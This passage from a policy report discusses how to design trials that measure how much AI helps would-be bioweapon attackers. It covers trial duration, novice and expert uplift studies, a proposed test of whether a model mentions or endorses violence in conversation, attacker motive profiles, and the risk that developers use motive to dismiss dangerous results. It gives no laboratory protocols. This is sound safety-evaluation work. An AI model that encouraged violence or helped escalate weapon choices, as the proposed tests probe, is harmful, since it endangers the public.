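Real plotters vary widely in persistence. Zhang cites a study of 272 terrorism cases in the United States between 1980 and 2016. Planning took 20 days or less in a quarter of the cases and more than nine months in another quarter. An eight-week trial may suit the first group of plotters but not the second, who seem more likely to finish making a virus.

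A short trial could overstate or understate how much AI helps committed attackers. In the cell-growing task, the AI group succeeded about six days earlier, which could decide the outcome for someone who would give up after a month but would hardly matter to someone prepared to work for a year. However, AI may help most with problems late in the work, which few participants reached, and a short trial would then understate the danger.

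Only longer trials could settle this, and they would take a lot of participants' time. Active Site's trial used nearly 24,000 hours, enough for only 12 people to work full-time for a year at 2,000 hours each. By the end of that year, the model they were testing would be outdated. Researchers could save time by starting some participants halfway, with the earlier steps already done.

Evaluators could also study who gives up. In Active Site's trial, 13 people with AI and 12 without it left early or missed too many sessions, so AI had no visible effect on dropout. But people paid by the hour have a reason to turn up even after they have lost hope. A trial that paid mainly for finishing would show more about whether AI keeps people going.

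### What an online study adds

Novices do much better with AI on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems. (This is a different Zhang from the one who surveyed developers' policies.) Ten participants had backgrounds outside science and engineering, in subjects such as English and film, and answered written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task, either with AI or without it.

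AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds. Going by the percentages, accuracy was about 3.4 times as high. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, but they had an advantage, with up to 90 minutes for each question while the experts had 15 to 30. On the longest task, which allowed up to 13 hours, AI made no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given every participant the most important scientific paper.

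These participants were probably better at using AI than most would-be attackers, since some had experience testing AI models. They were also less driven, as they earned $28 or $50 an hour and most of those who answered the written questions were staff with no reward for doing well.

The online study measures whether AI can supply knowledge, while the laboratory trial measures whether novices can use that knowledge within eight weeks. A patient attacker has much longer to learn to use it, so the online result may be the better guide to what AI will eventually enable that attacker to do.

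### Experts and governments

Neither study covers people who already have the relevant skills, and Active Site deliberately excluded them. Yet Righetti's figures attribute most of the risk before advanced AI to biologists with PhDs. Developers do consider such people. Anthropic's policy, for example, mentions "moderately resourced expert-backed teams".

Measuring how much AI helps experts would require a different kind of trial. Zhang suggests that an AI model would be more useful to a radicalized microbiologist as a collaborator or planner than as a source of knowledge. A trial for that profile would recruit people with PhDs and give them long planning tasks. Because many of them would succeed without AI, the share who succeed may reveal little about the model's effect. Researchers would learn more by measuring how much time the model saves participants and whether it lets them work outside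 their specialty.

When the actor is a government, the most useful measures are how much AI speeds up a weapons programme and how many specialists it replaces (see Sections 3 and 5). Researchers could give teams of scientists a harmless project and measure how much sooner they finish with AI, then remove some of the specialists and see whether the rest can still finish using AI.

Evaluators should also give the model as much computing power as a government could afford. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute, which found that models succeeded more often at cyber tasks when testers gave them more computing power. A test with less computing power would therefore underestimate what a state could do with the same model.

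Experts are scarce and expensive, so these trials would be small. Measuring how long each expert takes would help, because it gives more information per person than recording only whether they succeed. Secrecy is a harder problem. Results about experts are more dangerous to publish than results about novices, and a company cannot reproduce the conditions of a state weapons programme. Governments would have to run some of the tests themselves, and outsiders would have little chance to check them.

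### Whether a model makes people more willing to attack

Capability tests measure how much AI helps people who have already decided to do harm. Righetti's proposed tests cover finding a dangerous virus, coaching someone in the laboratory and planning an attack. Righetti notes that AI might also increase people's motivation or make bioterrorism more prominent in their minds, but proposes no test for either.

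Developers could test whether a model moves people toward or away from violence by running long conversations in which a person, or another AI model, plays someone with a grievance. Judges who do not know which model they are reading would record whether the model mentioned violence first, agreed that it was justified, or suggested a more destructive weapon than the user had in mind. They should also record whether the model argued against violence or urged the user to get help. A model that reliably talked people out of attacks would reduce the attempt rate, and a test that measured only harm would miss this.

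A simpler addition would be to ask participants in ordinary trials how likely they think they are to succeed. The choice rule in Section 7 depends on that belief, whether or not it is correct. In the online study, AI made people more confident, but even those who said they were 100% sure scored only about 45%. In Active Site's trial, participants with AI thought it less helpful in week eight than in week two, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. If would-be attackers react the same way, many people could start an attempt because of AI, and some of them could then find it less helpful than they expected.

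Researchers cannot ethically run the conversation test on people who are close to violence, and actors playing them may respond differently. Nobody knows how many real attempts a model with a bad score would cause, so the results could show that one model is worse than another but would not give a number for the formula in Section 9. Judges would also have to avoid penalizing a model for helping a novelist or for listening patiently to someone who is angry.

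### A profile fixed before the test

Zhang's taxonomy describes an attacker's capacities and how long they keep trying, but not their motive. Testers could cover motive with only a few additions: what the attacker wants, which weapons would serve that aim, and what the attacker would do after giving up. Each entry should affect the design of the test. "Hates society" is of little use by itself, but researchers could use "would give up after two weeks and use a gun" to decide how long the trial should last and what to compare.

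Testers should settle the motive profile before they see any results. Active Site registered its plan before the trial began, and its plan for analysing the data before the researchers knew who had been in which group. After the trial it lowered the standard for producing the virus, but nobody yet knew which group the change would favour. A company that rewrote a motive profile after a worrying result would not have this protection, because it could decide that the attackers were less patient than it had thought.

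The attacker profile may be wrong because the evidence on motive is so poor. Developers should therefore test several profiles, including one of a skilled and patient attacker who has no moral or strategic limits.

Records of real misuse can then improve the profiles. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the assessment of misuse into plausibility (whether an AI system can do a harmful thing at all), performance (how well it does it) and observed use (whether people actually use it that way). Goldstein and Sastry argue that observed use can provide evidence about intent and change what researchers test next. For example, the Yemeni group that used Claude in place of software engineers (see Section 8) is a good reason to add a profile of an armed group that has money and workshops but few engineers.

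A new case in the records can justify adding a profile or treating it as more urgent, but because people hide misuse, a lack of cases is a poor reason to remove one. Frequent revisions would make it hard to compare this year's model with last year's, so developers would need to keep at least one trial the same.

### One trial for two attackers

The table shows how researchers could redesign Active Site's trial for two very different profiles. The details of the new versions are only suggestions.

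| | Active Site's trial | Patient apocalyptic group | Lone attacker seeking quick notoriety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Novices working alone | Teams of five, one with a biology degree | Novices working alone |
| Time | 156 hours over eight weeks | Up to a year, with study between sessions | Two weeks |
| Task | Separate laboratory tasks | One harmless project from start to finish | A choice between that project and a much easier one |
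| Reward | Hourly pay and a bonus | Basic pay and a large bonus for finishing | Basic pay and a bonus that shrinks every day |
| Main result | Share of people who finish | Share of teams that finish, and how soon | Share who choose the hard project and stay with it |

The apocalyptic group gets no easier option, because guns and bombs cannot achieve its aim. Its members can also share the work and replace anyone who leaves, so the trial mainly measures what AI adds for a group that is unlikely to give up.

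A lone attacker who wants attention could get it next week with a gun. A trial modeled on this attacker should measure whether AI makes a harder project look attractive enough to choose over an easy one, and whether participants return to the easy one when the work goes badly. A bonus that shrinks over time imitates the attacker's impatience, but no bonus can imitate hatred or a wish to be famous.

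The two trials could give very different results for the same model. In a hypothetical example, AI raises the success rate from 1% to 2% for lone attackers and from 20% to 50% for groups. If ten lone attackers try for every group that does, AI adds 0.1 successes among lone attackers for every 0.3 among groups. If a hundred do, it adds one success among lone attackers for every 0.3 among groups, and lone attackers become the greater danger. A developer that can afford only one trial therefore needs at least a rough idea of how common each kind of attacker is.

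### Motive as an excuse

A company that considers motive could use it to explain away a dangerous result. If a trial showed that a new model helped novices make a virus, a manager who wanted to release the model on time could argue that hardly anyone wants an epidemic, and nobody could prove otherwise. Goldstein and Sastry warn that employees may have an incentive to play down risks, or to avoid testing for new ones, if they believe their company wants to release products. Avoiding a test is harder for outsiders to notice than playing down a result. A company that assumed all attackers were impatient would run only short trials, which are more likely to give reassuring results.

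Developers should therefore consider attackers' motives when deciding which tests to run first. But if a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer should add the safeguards it promised, whatever it believes about who might attack and why. A laboratory result is much firmer evidence than an estimate of how many people want an epidemic, which could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. A reassuring result is weaker evidence than a worrying one, however. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

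Under this rule, developers may never run a test that always comes last. To prevent this, they could run a short list of tests for the worst outcomes on every new model, regardless of the profiles, and let people outside the company approve the profiles. Goldstein and Sastry suggest that an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, could oversee some kinds of testing.

Strict thresholds can also block vaccine researchers and other legitimate scientists, even when very few people want to attack. Developers can reduce this problem by giving verified scientists more access, which is safer than assuming that nobody will misuse the model.
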